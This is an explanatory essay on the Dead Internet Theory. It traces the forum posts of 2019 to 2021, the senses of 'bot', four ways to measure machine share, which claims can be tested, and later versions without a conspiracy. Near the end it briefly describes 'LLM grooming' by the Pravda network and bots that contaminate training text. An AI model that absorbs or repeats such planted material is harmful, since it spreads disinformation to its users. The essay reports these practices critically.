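# The Dead Internet Theory: Its Origins, Its Claims and the Evidence

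## What bots are and four ways to count them

According to the Dead Internet Theory, machines now produce most of the activity and content on the internet, and the people still online are largely talking to software. The theory took shape on anonymous web forums around the start of the 2020s, before ChatGPT existed. Its original version also included the claim that somebody planned the change and is hiding it.

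Writers on the subject take three broad positions. The conspiracy version accepts both parts of the theory, that machines have displaced people and that a government or elite arranged this to manipulate the public. *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True* (Tiffany, 2021) brought this version to readers of The Atlantic. Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) reprints a passage from the article that describes one forum user's account of the plot. In that account, AI generates much of the "supposedly human-produced content" online, bots spread it, paid influencers may help, and the purpose is to control what people think and get them to buy things.

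The lean version of the theory leaves out the conspiracy and holds that machine-made content is displacing human content because the tools are cheap and advertising pays. Hal Berghel, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, defended a theory of this kind in a January 2026 magazine article. The university's notice describes his subject as the core of the dead internet theory without its conspiracy claims.

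Sceptics answer that people still make most of what other people read and watch, and that the internet feels empty for other reasons. Few dismiss the theory outright. The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* quotes Tiffany as conceding that it has "a morsel of truth to it". Mariani, in a 2023 essay for The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, called it "not true, at least not yet".

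The conspiracy and lean versions of the theory differ on motive. Supporters of the lean version and sceptics disagree mostly about how much online activity comes from bots. Researchers can try to measure this, but they must first decide what to count, which is difficult because "bot" has several meanings.

### What people mean by "bot"

A bot is any program that acts online without a person performing each action. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, found that the word has been ambiguous from the start. A 1997 book grouped page-indexing scripts, conversation programs and the automated characters of early text-based games into a single "bot kingdom". Security engineers later used "bot" for a computer that malicious software had taken over, and researchers studying Twitter used it for an automated account. Gorwa and Guilbeault suggest asking how a supposed bot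 works, what it can do and what its owner uses it for.

A crawler fetches web pages to index, copy or analyse them, and posts nothing. Google's crawler, Googlebot, visits websites so that Google can include them in search results. Crawlers can burden a site by requesting too many pages at once, so site owners publish a file, robots.txt, with rules on which pages crawlers should not fetch. Some newer crawlers gather text for AI companies. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPTBot, which collects web pages to train and improve the company's models.

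A click bot clicks on adverts or links to push up a count. Suppose a florist pays a small fee each time somebody clicks on the shop's advert. The owner of a website that carries the advert earns part of that fee, and can run a program that clicks on it repeatedly, so that the florist pays for visitors who don't exist. An early example, Clickbot.A, ran hidden inside web browsers on strangers' computers in 2006, so that its clicks seemed to come from many separate households.

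When the theory's supporters talk about bots, they usually mean social bots. These are social media accounts that post, reply or like, and that software runs wholly or mostly. Researchers define the term differently. In *The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), a social bot is a program that produces content and interacts with people while "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019) counts any account that algorithms control "completely or in part", which includes many more accounts. Many social bots are harmless. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) gives the example of RemindMeTweets, a defunct account that reminded users of a post after an interval they chose. But the same technique also lets one operator run thousands of accounts that all praise the same product.

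An account can be fake without being a bot. Gorwa and Guilbeault reserve the word "sockpuppet" for a false identity that a person operates by hand, such as the profiles that paid bloggers reportedly ran from an office near St Petersburg. Bots can also operate openly, as when a broadcaster's account automatically posts headlines under the broadcaster's own name. Researchers call accounts run partly by a person and partly by software "cyborgs", but there is no agreed threshold for how much automation turns a person's account into one.

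A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text to write fluent text on request. ChatGPT, which runs on such models, can draft a letter of complaint to a landlord in a few seconds. The model only writes the letter. A person may then paste it into a website, or a programmer may connect the model to an account that posts automatically. Whether a person or a model wrote a text is therefore a separate question from whether a person or a program runs the account that posted it. In 2018, according to Gorwa and Guilbeault, most social bots could not hold a conversation and instead either posted messages that someone had prepared or copied other users' messages.

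An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that browses or acts online, often on a person's instructions. For example, a person might tell an agent to compare kettle prices at several shops and order the cheapest. Mariani's essay describes an early agent, AutoGPT, which could search the internet, write and run its own code, and chain tasks together to pursue a user's goal. Agents make it harder to separate human visits from automated ones, because a program fetches the page for a person who wants what is on it. The same is true of simpler tools, such as OpenAI's second program, ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when somebody using ChatGPT opens a link. GPTBot, by contrast, collects pages that no user has asked to see.

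A content farm publishes cheap articles in bulk to attract visitors from search engines and sell advertising. A page on how long to boil an egg that opens with several paragraphs on the history of eggs probably comes from one. Content farms existed before language models and long relied on badly paid writers, so a person may have written a page even if it is formulaic filler.

A recommendation feed, such as TikTok's opening screen, is a list of posts that software selects and orders for each user, based on what that user seems likely to look at. *The Dead Internet Theory* (Muzumdar, Cheemalapati and colleagues, 2025) describes how social media companies moved from showing posts in chronological order to using recommendation feeds, which favour popular, sensational and emotionally charged material. The feed determines which posts reach an audience, though it writes none itself and has no account.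 Two users of the same site can therefore come away with different ideas of who is on it.

### Four quantities

The forum post that gave the theory its best-known form had the words "Most of the Internet is Fake" in its title. "Most of the internet" could refer to at least four things.

One way to count bots is by their share of page requests. A request is a message a browser or other program sends to a website's server to get a page. Every visit counts, so a crawler that checks one unchanged page every hour adds 24 requests a day but no content. Companies that carry or protect web traffic can count requests as they pass, but they have to tell automated requests from human ones partly by inference.

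Item share is the portion of published posts, articles or pages that machines wrote. It depends heavily on whether the count includes only new items or everything still online. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts all the pages present in successive snapshots of the web, and contrasts this with earlier studies that looked at newly published pages. If a website has 800 old pages written by people and adds 200 new ones, half of them written by machines, then machines wrote 50% of its new pages but 10% of all its pages. Item share also depends on how the count treats mixed authorship. Visokay and colleagues include text that a model revised as well as text that it generated, so a person's article can enter their count after a model has edited it.

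Account share is the proportion of user accounts run by software. It counts every account equally, whether the account posts a thousand times a day or has never posted. The figure also depends on the definition of a bot. Under the "in part" wording, a shopkeeper who schedules posts a week ahead might qualify as one.

The remaining measure is viewing share, the share of what people see. It weights each item by the number of times people look at it, so it comes closest to the experience the theory describes. It is also the hardest to obtain from outside a company. Gorwa and Guilbeault report that Twitter dismissed academic studies of bots on its platform by arguing that the data open to researchers did not reflect what users saw. View counts do not solve this problem, because bots can load posts too. When researchers tried to estimate the reach of Russian-linked Facebook pages during the 2016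 US election, others objected that automated accounts might have produced some of the recorded views, and nobody outside the company could check.

### One invented site, counted four ways

Suppose an invented discussion site has 100 posts and 500 accounts. Software wrote 90 of the posts, and bots hold 5 of the accounts. People wrote the other 10 posts and hold the other 495 accounts. Over a week, people view pages 1,000 times, and crawlers request pages 1,500 times. (For simplicity, each human view counts as one request.) Of the human views, 950 go to the 10 posts people wrote.

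| Quantity | Machine part | Total | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published items | 90 posts | 100 posts | 90% |
| Page requests | 1,500 requests | 2,500 requests | 60% |
| Accounts | 5 accounts | 500 accounts | 1% |
| What people see | 50 views | 1,000 views | 5% |

All four percentages are correct, and they describe the same site in the same week. A journalist could accurately report that machines write 90% of it or that 99% of its members are human, but the two reports would give readers different impressions of the site.

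The gap between 90% and 1% arises because bots can post without rest. If the five bots wrote all 90 machine posts, they averaged 18 each, while nearly all of the 495 people only read. The gap between 90% and 5% arises because readers mostly viewed the human posts. Each human post drew 95 views on average and each machine post about half a view, so most of the machine posts may have had no human reader.

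A formula connects these last two figures. Let *p* be the machine share of posts, and let *r* be the average number of human views per machine post divided by the average number per human post. The machine share of what people see is then *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*). On the invented site, *p* is 0.9 and *r* is roughly 0.006, which gives 5%. If people viewed machine posts as often as human ones, *r* would be 1 and the machine share of what they see would be 90%, the same as the machine share of posts. Estimating what people see from a count of posts therefore requires a separate estimate of *r*.

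Each quantity can also change while the others stay the same. If the crawlers come twice as often, they make 3,000 of 4,000 requests, and their share of requests rises from 60% to 75%. If somebody registers 500 more bot accounts and leaves them idle, bots hold 505 of 1,000 accounts, a majority. Visitors wouldn't notice either change. But if the owners install a recommendation feed that puts machine posts at the top, and 700 of the 1,000 human views now go to those posts, their share of views rises from 5% to 70%. Visitors would notice that change, even though the posts, the accounts and the number of requests are the same as before.

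### How a true figure misleads

People who write about bots do confuse these quantities. Gorwa and Guilbeault noticed that articles on social media bots often opened with a striking figure for bots' share of web traffic, taken from security and hosting companies. The bots in those figures were mainly crawlers and similar tools, which never interact with users on a social platform. Muzumdar and colleagues make the same mistake in a paper on the Dead Internet Theory. They cite an estimate of automated web traffic as evidence about social media, and say that the systems responsible create "artificial interactions that mimic genuine human activity". Some bots do that, but the crawlers on the invented site made 1,500 requests without replying to anybody, and those requests would still have raised the estimate.

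*Dream machine* (2026), a work on the creative economy, cites figures for traffic and newly published content and concludes that "the maths had quietly inverted" since 2021, when the "cultural water" was still mostly human. If "cultural water" means anything countable, it means what people see, which neither figure measures.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake if they call the invented site healthy because few of its accounts are bots, even though those bots write nearly everything on it. The share of requests made by bots is a poor measure of how much online conversation comes from them, but it matters to anyone who pays for servers or sells advertising. As Fortune (2026) pointed out, the web's business model is based on the assumption that visitors are human.

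Different versions of the theory depend on different quantities. The 2021 post called the internet "empty and devoid of people", which is a claim about accounts and about whom a user interacts with online. According to an explainer in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, the theory does not claim that most of a person's own interactions are fake. A high account share would do little to support or refute that reading. Even an accurate viewing share would not show how the viewing affects people. Mihăilescu, in *The 'Dead Internet Theory' and the rise of synthetic politics*, asks whether automated political activity "changes minds or merely creates the illusion of influence", which cannot be determined by counting views. None of the four quantities reveals a motive either, because a government programme and ten thousand unconnected advertising schemes could produce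 exactly the same numbers.

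## The original forum posts of 2019 to 2021 and their claims

Website operators were worrying about fake visitors years before anyone posted the Dead Internet Theory. According to YouTube, at one point in 2013 the site got as much traffic from bots posing as people as from real visitors. Some employees feared that the software for catching fake views would start treating fake traffic as real and real traffic as fake, which engineers called "the Inversion". The New York Times described the episode in *The strange business of buying and selling fake YouTube views* (2018), which the Malaysian newspaper New Straits Times also carried.

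The fear arose from the way such software learns, as the journalist Max Read explained in a WNYC radio interview, *When the Internet Is Mostly Fake*. YouTube's system analysed samples of behaviour, classed what most visitors did as human, and treated the minority who behaved differently as probable bots. Suppose a much cruder system sorts views into two patterns and labels the more common one human. If 600 views come from people, who skip about in the video, and 400 come from bots, which play it straight through, the labels are correct. If somebody then buys another 300 bot views, bots have 700 of the 1,300, and the same rule labels every bot a person and every person a bot. Read said this "never quite happened" on YouTube, although fake traffic came close to half of the total.

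Fake YouTube views were cheap. Martin Vassilev, who sold them from his home in Ottawa, paid a wholesaler about a dollar per thousand and charged $13.99. A New York Times reporter ordered thousands of views from nine sellers, and nearly all the orders arrived within about two weeks. One of the sellers, Devumi, had supplied 196 million views in three years. Its customers included musicians, an employee of the Russian state-funded broadcaster RT and a filmmaker who worked for an American political group. YouTube said it tried to keep fake views below 1% of the total. The Times pointed out that, with billions of views a day, tens of millions of fake ones could still be getting through.

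### Max Read's "How Much of the Internet Is Fake?"

Read borrowed the engineers' term for a December 2018 article in New York magazine, "How Much of the Internet Is Fake? Turns Out, a Lot of It, Actually", which the best-known Dead Internet post later cited as support. Read argued that the web's audience figures were partly fake, as were many of its businesses, much of its content and some of its people.

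One of his cases was a fraud that the US Justice Department began prosecuting that November. As Read described it in Spokane Public Radio's *How Much Of The Internet Is Fake?* (2018), the fraudsters had built a replica of the internet. Fake users with fake social media profiles simulated mouse movements on fake websites, and only the adverts were real. Advertisers pay more to appear beside respected journalism, so a fraudster can imitate the site of a magazine such as Vogue, send bots to it and charge advertisers for the audience. A milder case was Lil Miquela, an Instagram celebrity with a computer-generated face on a human model's body. Whoever ran the account could sell sponsored posts, as human influencers do.

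Read also wrote that studies generally put the human share of web traffic below 60%. Gillespie (2018) repeated the figure in the magazine *Reason*, in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're a Bot*, and asked whether it was really a problem. The figure is a share of all page requests, including those made by crawlers, and Read did not base his argument on it. He wrote that the internet had passed the Inversion in 2018 "not in some strict numerical sense" but "in the perceptual sense", meaning that real things had begun to look fake to him, and fake things real. He gave the example of Twitter users who accused Netflix of inventing a wave of jokes about its film *Bird Box*. When he looked into it, he found ordinary people who liked the film.

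People who worked with audience figures found this description familiar. Hmm Daily's *No One Is Prepared to Come to Grips With Unreality* (2018) collected some of their responses, including one from Ellen Pao, a former chief executive of Reddit. Pao wrote that nobody had worked out how to count logged-out mobile users, because the same person looked like a new user each time their phone switched between masts. Audience figures could therefore be badly wrong even without bots.

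Read described widespread fakery but no conspiracy. He blamed a business culture that rewarded growth at any cost, and he thought people online had lost trust in one another more than they had lost the truth. He also noticed that online politics had taken on a "Gnostic sense", a feeling that the visible world is a swindle hiding a real one. He connected this with YouTube commentators who promise to show viewers what is being hidden from them. Mariani, in The New Atlantis, traces the same unease back to 2014, when journalists raised alarms about invented supporters of Gamergate, an online campaign that grew out of video game culture. In 2016 journalists raised similar alarms about Russian "troll farms".

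### Three posts, much of it one text

The claim of a plot appeared about nine months after Read's article. The earliest known version of the theory is an anonymous post dated 16 September 2019, and sources disagree about where it appeared. *The Dead Internet Theory: Manipulation and Misinformation* (Fitch, 2024), a student paper that draws on the forum threads themselves, names Wizardchan. *Dead Internet Theory*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, and the magazine Dazed both give either 4chan or Wizardchan. Both sites are imageboards, where people post pictures and text without giving a name. 4chan deletes old threads as new ones arrive, so an anonymous post there is hard to trace unless somebody saved a copy.

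The 2019 author compares the modern internet to a "hot air balloon with nothing inside" and contrasts it with the internet of 2007 and earlier. The core of the conspiracy version is already in the post, which describes AI networks and paid influencers probably working for the government and other powerful people. On 25 September 2020 somebody copied the post to /x/, 4chan's board for the paranormal, and asked what other users thought. More than 330 replies followed over the next few days.

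On 5 January 2021 a user named IlluminatiPirate reposted the text on Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, a small forum with a board for esoteric subjects. (Fitch dates the thread to 6 January, a difference that time zones could explain.) IlluminatiPirate acknowledged earlier posts on Wizardchan and Agora Road, and added a rough timeline with 2017 as the turning point. According to Scroll.media's *Will There Be More Bots Than People?*, IlluminatiPirate also claimed to be right-wing and named Facebook, Google and Twitter in particular as manipulators.

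IlluminatiPirate reposted another author's work, so writers often credit IlluminatiPirate with older ideas. Fitch, for example, describes IlluminatiPirate comparing what appeared on a phone and on a computer, but Know Your Meme lists a similar comparison among the claims of the 2019 post. Later material gets mixed in too. Know Your Meme describes an image in the Agora Road thread of somebody on 4chan using ChatGPT to compose a reply. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost two years after the thread began, so either somebody added the image later or it shows an earlier program. The image is not evidence of what IlluminatiPirate knew in January 2021.

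Fluent machine text existed when these posts appeared. Since about 2019, a section of Reddit called r/SubSimulatorGPT2 has openly consisted of bots that run on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Fitch found a post there about a mother's death from cancer, followed by condolences from the same account, all of it invented by a bot. But the forum posters dated the takeover to several years before GPT-2.

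Users of the small forums where the theory grew had reasons to like a story in which the popular internet was fake. Wizardchan described itself as a place for aspiring lifelong virgins, and its rules forbade users to mention romantic relationships. On Agora Road, established users abused newcomers and told them to go to Reddit. Fitch found a shared contempt for "normies", meaning people with jobs, degrees or partners, along with a good deal of racism and misogyny. Fitch argues that the theory gave these users a common enemy and a flattering role. They reasoned that their forums were too obscure for the government to bother with, so they were among the few real people still talking to each other.

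### The Atlantic and YouTube

Tiffany came across the Agora Road thread in the month it appeared and wrote about it for The Atlantic on 31 August 2021. The article also ran under the headline "Maybe You Missed It, but the Internet 'Died' Five Years Ago". Tiffany opened with some oddly similar tweets that began "i hate texting", then called the thread the theory's "ur-text", or original source. People still describe it that way, although part of the thread was copied.

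Other outlets picked up the story within weeks. Futurism's *Bots on Bots* summarised the thread. The writer at Boing Boing thought the theory was obvious nonsense, but felt obliged to assure readers that a real person had written the article. The YouTube channel All Time posted the first of three videos on 13 September, and the three eventually drew more than 1.8 million views. The Why Files, another channel, followed in March 2022, and the channel ColdFusion posted "The Internet is Fake" in June 2023. When Fitch wrote in April 2024, the ColdFusion video had more than 776,000 views and the Agora Road thread had just over 300,000. If those counts are genuine, far more people have encountered the theory through retellings than through the original thread.

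Agora Road's users did not welcome the attention. Some thought that fame would attract bots, and in January 2022 one of them started a thread asking whether the forum was already part of the dead internet. A user named Calico_jack thought it only "a matter of time before the bots come". People accused each other of being AI, and others jokingly confessed. Nobody could prove they were human, because a well-made bot would also post a convincing denial. Anyone who tries to test the theory by asking accounts whether they are human will have the same problem.

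### Setup and thesis

IlluminatiPirate describes an internet where machines have displaced people, and calls this description the "setup". The thesis, which IlluminatiPirate treats as obvious once the reader accepts the setup, is that the US government is using AI to carry out a "gaslighting of the entire world population". On this account, the government uses software that behaves like a crowd to make people doubt their sense that the internet is empty.

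The stated purpose is to "manufacture consumers" for "newly-normalised cultural products". IlluminatiPirate does not explain the mechanism in detail, but it is easy to reconstruct. People are more likely to try a film or a fashion if they see thousands of strangers enjoying it, so whoever runs bots posing as those strangers can influence what becomes popular. The post also makes a broader claim, that bots and paid staff post and reply to advance whatever agenda their employers have. The alleged plot therefore has political as well as commercial aims, and involves corporations as well as the government.

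Sources give slightly different dates for the internet's death. Tiffany's summary, which Boing Boing reprinted, puts it in 2016 or early 2017, IlluminatiPirate's timeline has 2017 as the turning point, and the British magazine Prospect gives 2015 or 2016 as the usual answer. The dates matter for testing the theory because they all fall years before ChatGPT. A flood of machine-written articles in 2024 could show that the internet was dying then, but not whether it had died in 2016.

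A sympathetic reader could defend the theory as follows. By 2018, large-scale fakery was well documented. Bot traffic had matched human traffic on YouTube, and criminals had built entire fake audiences for advertisers. The companies that could count the fakes kept their data private, as Read complained of Facebook, so outsiders could not check their reassurances. Customers kept paying for fake popularity, which suggests that they thought it worked. If a man in Ottawa could supply millions of views from home, a government could do much more, and it would have good reason to keep quiet about it. Meanwhile, longtime imageboard users noticed that threads were repeating, acquaintances were missing and entertainment had become more alike, and a single hidden cause would explain all of this.

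The claim of a takeover in 2016 is weakest on the technology. Gorwa and Guilbeault found that most social bots in 2018 could not hold a conversation, and the publicly known tools of 2016 were no better. A takeover that year would therefore have needed either a very large paid workforce or secret AI well ahead of anything in public. *Dead Internet*, an undated blog post by a believer, includes secret AI in its definition of the theory, claiming that AI is "considerably more advanced at present than we have been led to believe". Believers who accept that premise can explain a great deal with it, but they lose most of the ways they might find out they were wrong, because evidence about known technology no longer counts against them.

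The other dispute is about motive. The writer at Boing Boing objected that companies already manipulate people openly to sell things, so a secret government programme is not needed to explain it. The blogger behind *Dead Internet* rejected this kind of explanation, arguing that greed did not make Twitter ban its most interesting users and that Google had no profit motive for making its search engine useless. In the blogger's view, companies that lose money by damaging their own products must want something else. This is probably the best argument for a plot over a purely commercial explanation, but it works only if the changes lost the companies money, and the blogger offers no figures.

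The thesis that a government is using large numbers of bots to deceive people can be true only if those bots exist. But IlluminatiPirate could be right about the bots and wrong about who is behind them.

### The evidence in the posts

Much of the evidence comes from one person's memories of 4chan. The 2019 author remembers threads that appeared in 2015 and then again in 2016 and later, with "the same text, pics and replies". Anyone can repost an old opening message, but repeating every reply as well would be tedious by hand and simple for a program. The author offers no record beyond memory, but other people have saved copies of many 4chan threads, which could be searched for matches.

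The same author had known internet users who vanished one day without a goodbye. Under the theory, they might have been real people who left the site to the bots, or bots that somebody switched off. Because the disappearances fit the theory either way, they are not strong evidence for either explanation. IlluminatiPirate also remembered a 4chan account that kept asking people questions "as if trying to understand the emotions of the posters". Suspicion had led IlluminatiPirate to look for evidence, but Fitch notes that the poster had no proof that the account was automated.

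One of the stranger claims is that some memes, the joke images that users copy and alter, may be stages in the growth of a single "entity" that had lived on 4chan since its first day. The 2019 author sees "a clear evolution" from Raptor Jesus, a picture of Christ with a dinosaur's head, through a character called Bachelor Frog to the cartoon frog Pepe. Dated copies could establish the order in which the images appeared, but they could not easily show that anything had planned it, because people who copy and alter each other's jokes also produce a line of gradually changing images.

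The posts also contain claims about culture. The 2019 author used the term "algorithm fiction" for stories that follow the same template and cater to "the lowest common denominator", and concluded that algorithms were manufacturing modern fiction. IlluminatiPirate also included films, television and music, but exempted anime, or Japanese animation, on the ground that it was not popular. Fitch attributes the exemption to IlluminatiPirate's own enthusiasm for anime. The exemption does make the claim partly testable, since it implies that anime should be less formulaic than more popular entertainment.

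The 2019 author also suspected that some YouTube personalities, actors and politicians did not exist. They might be computer-generated, or they might be deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body. Both techniques existed by then. Lil Miquela, a computer-generated character, had an audience on Instagram, and a Reddit user had released a deepfake program for home computers in January 2018. Neither example shows that any particular politician is invented. The author's suspicion resembles a concern of Read's, who told WNYC that he was less afraid of people believing fake videos than of people dismissing real ones as fake.

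The comparison of phone and computer comes closest to an experiment. According to the 2019 author, entire threads with many replies appeared on one device but not the other. In Fitch's account, IlluminatiPirate scrolled through Facebook and Reddit on both devices at once and found posts that appeared on only one. IlluminatiPirate concluded that websites were secretly choosing who could see what. The design is sensible as far as it goes, because it changes the device but keeps the person and the time the same. A careful repetition would also use the same account and settings on both devices, and would record the address of each missing post so that others could look for it.

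### What later supporters added

On 2 September 2021, two days after the article in The Atlantic, an Agora Road user called AnonymousNUP posted what looked like much better evidence. AnonymousNUP had searched Google for "climate change" and seen a total of 942 million results, but the list ended on the nineteenth page, after 483 results, some of which led to broken or abandoned sites. AnonymousNUP called the internet a "Potemkin village", after the sham settlements that supposedly impressed visitors to eighteenth-century Russia, and argued that Google was inflating its totals to seem trustworthy, so that people would keep using it and remain open to manipulation.

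In October 2022 a user of r/conspiracy, a Reddit forum, offered a quicker version. The user suggested searching for any term, then clicking the link that repeats the search with the excluded results, and said this would show the true number. Most of the earlier evidence depended on somebody's memory, but anyone can repeat this test in a minute and see the number drop. The meaning of the drop depends on how Google calculates its first figure.

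Other additions tied the theory to unrelated disputes. In January 2023 another r/conspiracy user posted a screenshot of an article that said some doctors who had supported masks, vaccines and lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic did not exist. The post gained more than 900 upvotes in two months. The claim can be checked against medical registers. But proving that a doctor was fake would not show who had created the account, and a prankster or a lone enthusiast could have done it as easily as a government.

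By then "the Dead Internet Theory" could refer to quite different beliefs. In a 2025 chapter of *Market-Oriented Disinformation Research*, Carlos Diaz Ruiz distinguished a "weak" form from a "strong" one. In the weak form, a group of elites uses bots to shape public discussion. This is close to what IlluminatiPirate believed, and it is still a conspiracy theory, so it is not the same as the lean version.

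In the strong form of the theory, a catastrophe has already destroyed society, and some entity, perhaps aliens or a highly advanced AI, keeps people online so that they do not find out. Prospect suggests reading the theory as a similar thought experiment about how long the last human on the internet would take to notice that they were alone. Taken literally, the strong form drops the motive in the original posts, because a ruined society would have little use for manufactured consumers.

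### Which claims can be tested

A claim is testable if outsiders could collect data that would look different if the claim were false. It is partly testable if the available data could settle only some of it, or if a company holds the decisive records. It is untestable if a believer could reconcile it with any result.

| Claim | Can outsiders test it? | Data that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines produce most online activity and content | Partly | Traffic logs, such as those behind Imperva's 2016 report; samples of pages and accounts; platforms' own viewing records |
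| The change happened around 2016 or 2017 | Partly | The same measurements for each year from about 2010; records of what text-writing programs could do at the time |
| Whole 4chan threads reappear with the same replies | Yes | Saved copies of 4chan threads, searched for identical conversations |
| Familiar users vanished because machines replaced them | Partly | Dates of accounts' last posts; interviews with people who left |
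| Memes evolve by design | Partly | Dated copies of the images; testimony from people who made them |
| Algorithms write popular fiction | Partly | Drafts, contracts and testimony from writers; measurements of how formulaic stories were before and after 2016 |
| Certain public figures are computer-generated | Yes, for a named person | Public appearances, official records and witnesses |
| Websites show different threads on phones and computers | Yes | Simultaneous visits from both devices with the same account and settings |
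| Google exaggerates how much it can find | Partly | Stated and reachable totals for many searches; Google's records of its index |
| Some doctors who supported COVID-19 measures never existed | Yes, for a named doctor | Medical registers, employers' records and the history of each account |
| The US government coordinates the deception | Partly | Leaked or declassified files, contracts, court records and platforms' reports on fake accounts |
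| The purpose is to manufacture consumers | Partly | Internal documents or testimony from the people responsible |
| Secret AI was far ahead of public AI | Partly for the past; not for AI that remains secret | Declassified research, patents and testimony from former staff |
| Society has collapsed and the internet hides it | No | None that a believer could not dismiss as part of the deception |

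## The later version without a conspiracy

The 2016 takeover described in the forum posts would have needed secret AI or a huge hidden workforce. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection could produce fluent text for almost nothing. Writers who thought machines were filling the internet no longer had to suppose that a government had hidden technology, and many stopped mentioning a government at all.

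In February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Timothy Shoup of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies said that AI might generate 99% to 99.9% of online content by 2025 to 2030 if GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, "gets loose". Supporters of the Dead Internet Theory soon cited the prediction as evidence, although it was conditional and about the future.

By 2025 the phrase had appeared in medical journals. *Evidence-Based Analysis of AI Chatbots in Oncology Patient Education* (2025) defines the theory as the idea that bots produce "a meaningful fraction" of what looks like human engagement, and leaves out the government plot. Its concern is that people with cancer might learn that the comfort they received in a support forum came from a language model. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2025), an ethics centre at DePauw University, connects the theory with the philosophical problem of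 other minds, that nobody can directly observe anyone else's mind. People may have practical reasons to worry about this online, though they seldom do in person.

Later writers also tend to overstate the theory's age. In April 2024 Fast Company Middle East's *Is the ‘Dead Internet’ theory suddenly coming true* described it as seven or eight years old, and Tecnológico de Monterrey, a Mexican university, says it began more than ten years ago. The earliest known post is from September 2019. These writers may have confused the date the theory began with the date the internet supposedly died, and the mistake makes the original authors look more far-sighted than they were.

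### Mariani, Walter, Sommerer and Berghel

Robert Mariani's 2023 essay in The New Atlantis also describes an internet filled with bots, but places it in the near future. Mariani blames "other people wielding new and powerful tools" rather than the government, chiefly the owners of spam websites and fake Instagram accounts. He did not think GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could reason, but he thought it didn't need to, because a bot only has to fool people and spam filters. If he is right, a dead internet doesn't require secret technology.

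Mariani then imagined the internet of 2026. People have retreated to platforms that charge a fee or check identities, while bots overrun open sites such as Reddit and 4chan. Some Reddit bots advertise products and try to contaminate the text that other bots collect for training. Platforms "heaven-ban" suspected bots, which means secretly surrounding them with pleasant fake content so that they stay out of the way. Sometimes a platform does this to a person by mistake, and users begin to fear that they are each living in a private dead internet. The platforms are only defending themselves against spam, and nobody in the story sets out to isolate anyone.

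Yoshija Walter's 2024 column in the academic journal AI & Society discusses artificial influencers, computer-generated personalities with social media followings, of which Lil Miquela was an early example. Walter keeps the theory's claim of displacement but leaves out the conspirators, and he says that people can now observe what was once speculation. Tecnológico de Monterrey summarises his definition as an internet full of AI-generated content, with human activity pushed into the background. Seeing several artificial influencers does not show that human activity has moved into the background, because that depends on how much of everything else comes from people.

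In a 2025 article in the journal Philosophy & Technology, Thomas Sommerer explains the dead internet using the ideas of the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard. OwnYourAI's *Baudrillard and the Dead Internet Theory* quotes a passage from his explanation. Baudrillard thought that signs, such as words and pictures, could stop representing things and take their meaning from other signs instead. An AI-generated picture of a log cabin, for example, resembles other pictures of cabins but doesn't show a real one. Sommerer keeps the theory's claim that human content is being displaced, but drops the claim that anyone planned it. He doesn't regard the theory as scientific, but thinks it reflects how the public sees the internet.

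Sommerer also calls the dead internet "not an accident but an inevitable event", a stronger claim than Mariani's or Walter's. If people publish machine-made material for the advertising money, changing who gets paid could reduce it. Mihăilescu warns that people discussing politics have a similar habit of too readily accepting technological determinism, the belief that technology determines what happens to a society.

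The word "leaner" comes from Hal Berghel's January 2026 article in the magazine Computer. Berghel wants a theory "stripped of paranoia, prejudice, politics and polemic". He keeps the claims that algorithmic and AI-generated content is spreading, that some people struggle to tell it from human work, and that mistrust and misinformation follow. He thinks that conspiracy theorists added absurd claims to these plausible observations, and that readers then mistakenly rejected both.

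His main example, however, is the Pravda network, a non-commercial group of pro-Russian websites. According to UNLV, Berghel presents it as the most prominent case of a disinformation "superspreader" that benefits from generative AI. It uses synthetic fake news and "LLM grooming", which means planting material online so that language models will absorb and repeat it. Such a campaign has to be planned, so Berghel accepts that organised deception is part of the problem, although he rejects the idea that one plot explains the whole internet. He also argues that the core theory predicted this kind of activity. Mariani's marketing bots, which contaminate training text, are closer to LLM grooming than anything in IlluminatiPirate's account of bots that manipulate people.

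Muzumdar and colleagues' version falls between the old theory and the new one. They redefine the theory around engagement (likes, comments and shares) and advertising revenue, but still describe corporations and some governments using feeds and censorship to suppress dissent. They also say that platforms began using bots to like, comment on and share posts so that users would stay longer and see more adverts. If this were true and secret, it would be a conspiracy with a commercial motive. But they offer little support for it. For the claim that bots kept users on the platforms longer, they cite a study of how TikTok personalises its feed.

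### What Altman and Ohanian said

*Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes two well-known technology executives who lent some support to the theory in the autumn of 2025. In September Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he had not given the theory much credit before, but that there now seemed to be "really a lot of LLM-run twitter accounts". Altman was giving his impression of one platform, without any figures. He did not say that bots outnumbered people or that anybody was coordinating them.

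Ohanian went further on the TBPN podcast on 13 October. He said that "so much of the internet is now just dead", and mentioned both bots and "quasi-AI, LinkedIn slop". Real people may well have posted much of that LinkedIn material after a model helped them write it, so his description appears to cover some human users as well as bots. At a technology conference two weeks later he reportedly said that the theory "is real", but he did not allege a government plot either.

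Both men had business interests in the subject. Altman's company sells the kind of model that runs such accounts, so he had little to gain by drawing attention to them. Ohanian had more to gain, since he invests in technology companies and predicted on the podcast that a "verifiably human" kind of social media would emerge. In January 2026 he helped relaunch the link-sharing site Digg, which closed two months later, partly because of bots. Both men may still be right, but their remarks are not measurements. Rogelberg adds that data from security firms increasingly confirms IlluminatiPirate's worldview, but her figures are for web traffic, not accounts.

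### How it could happen without a plan

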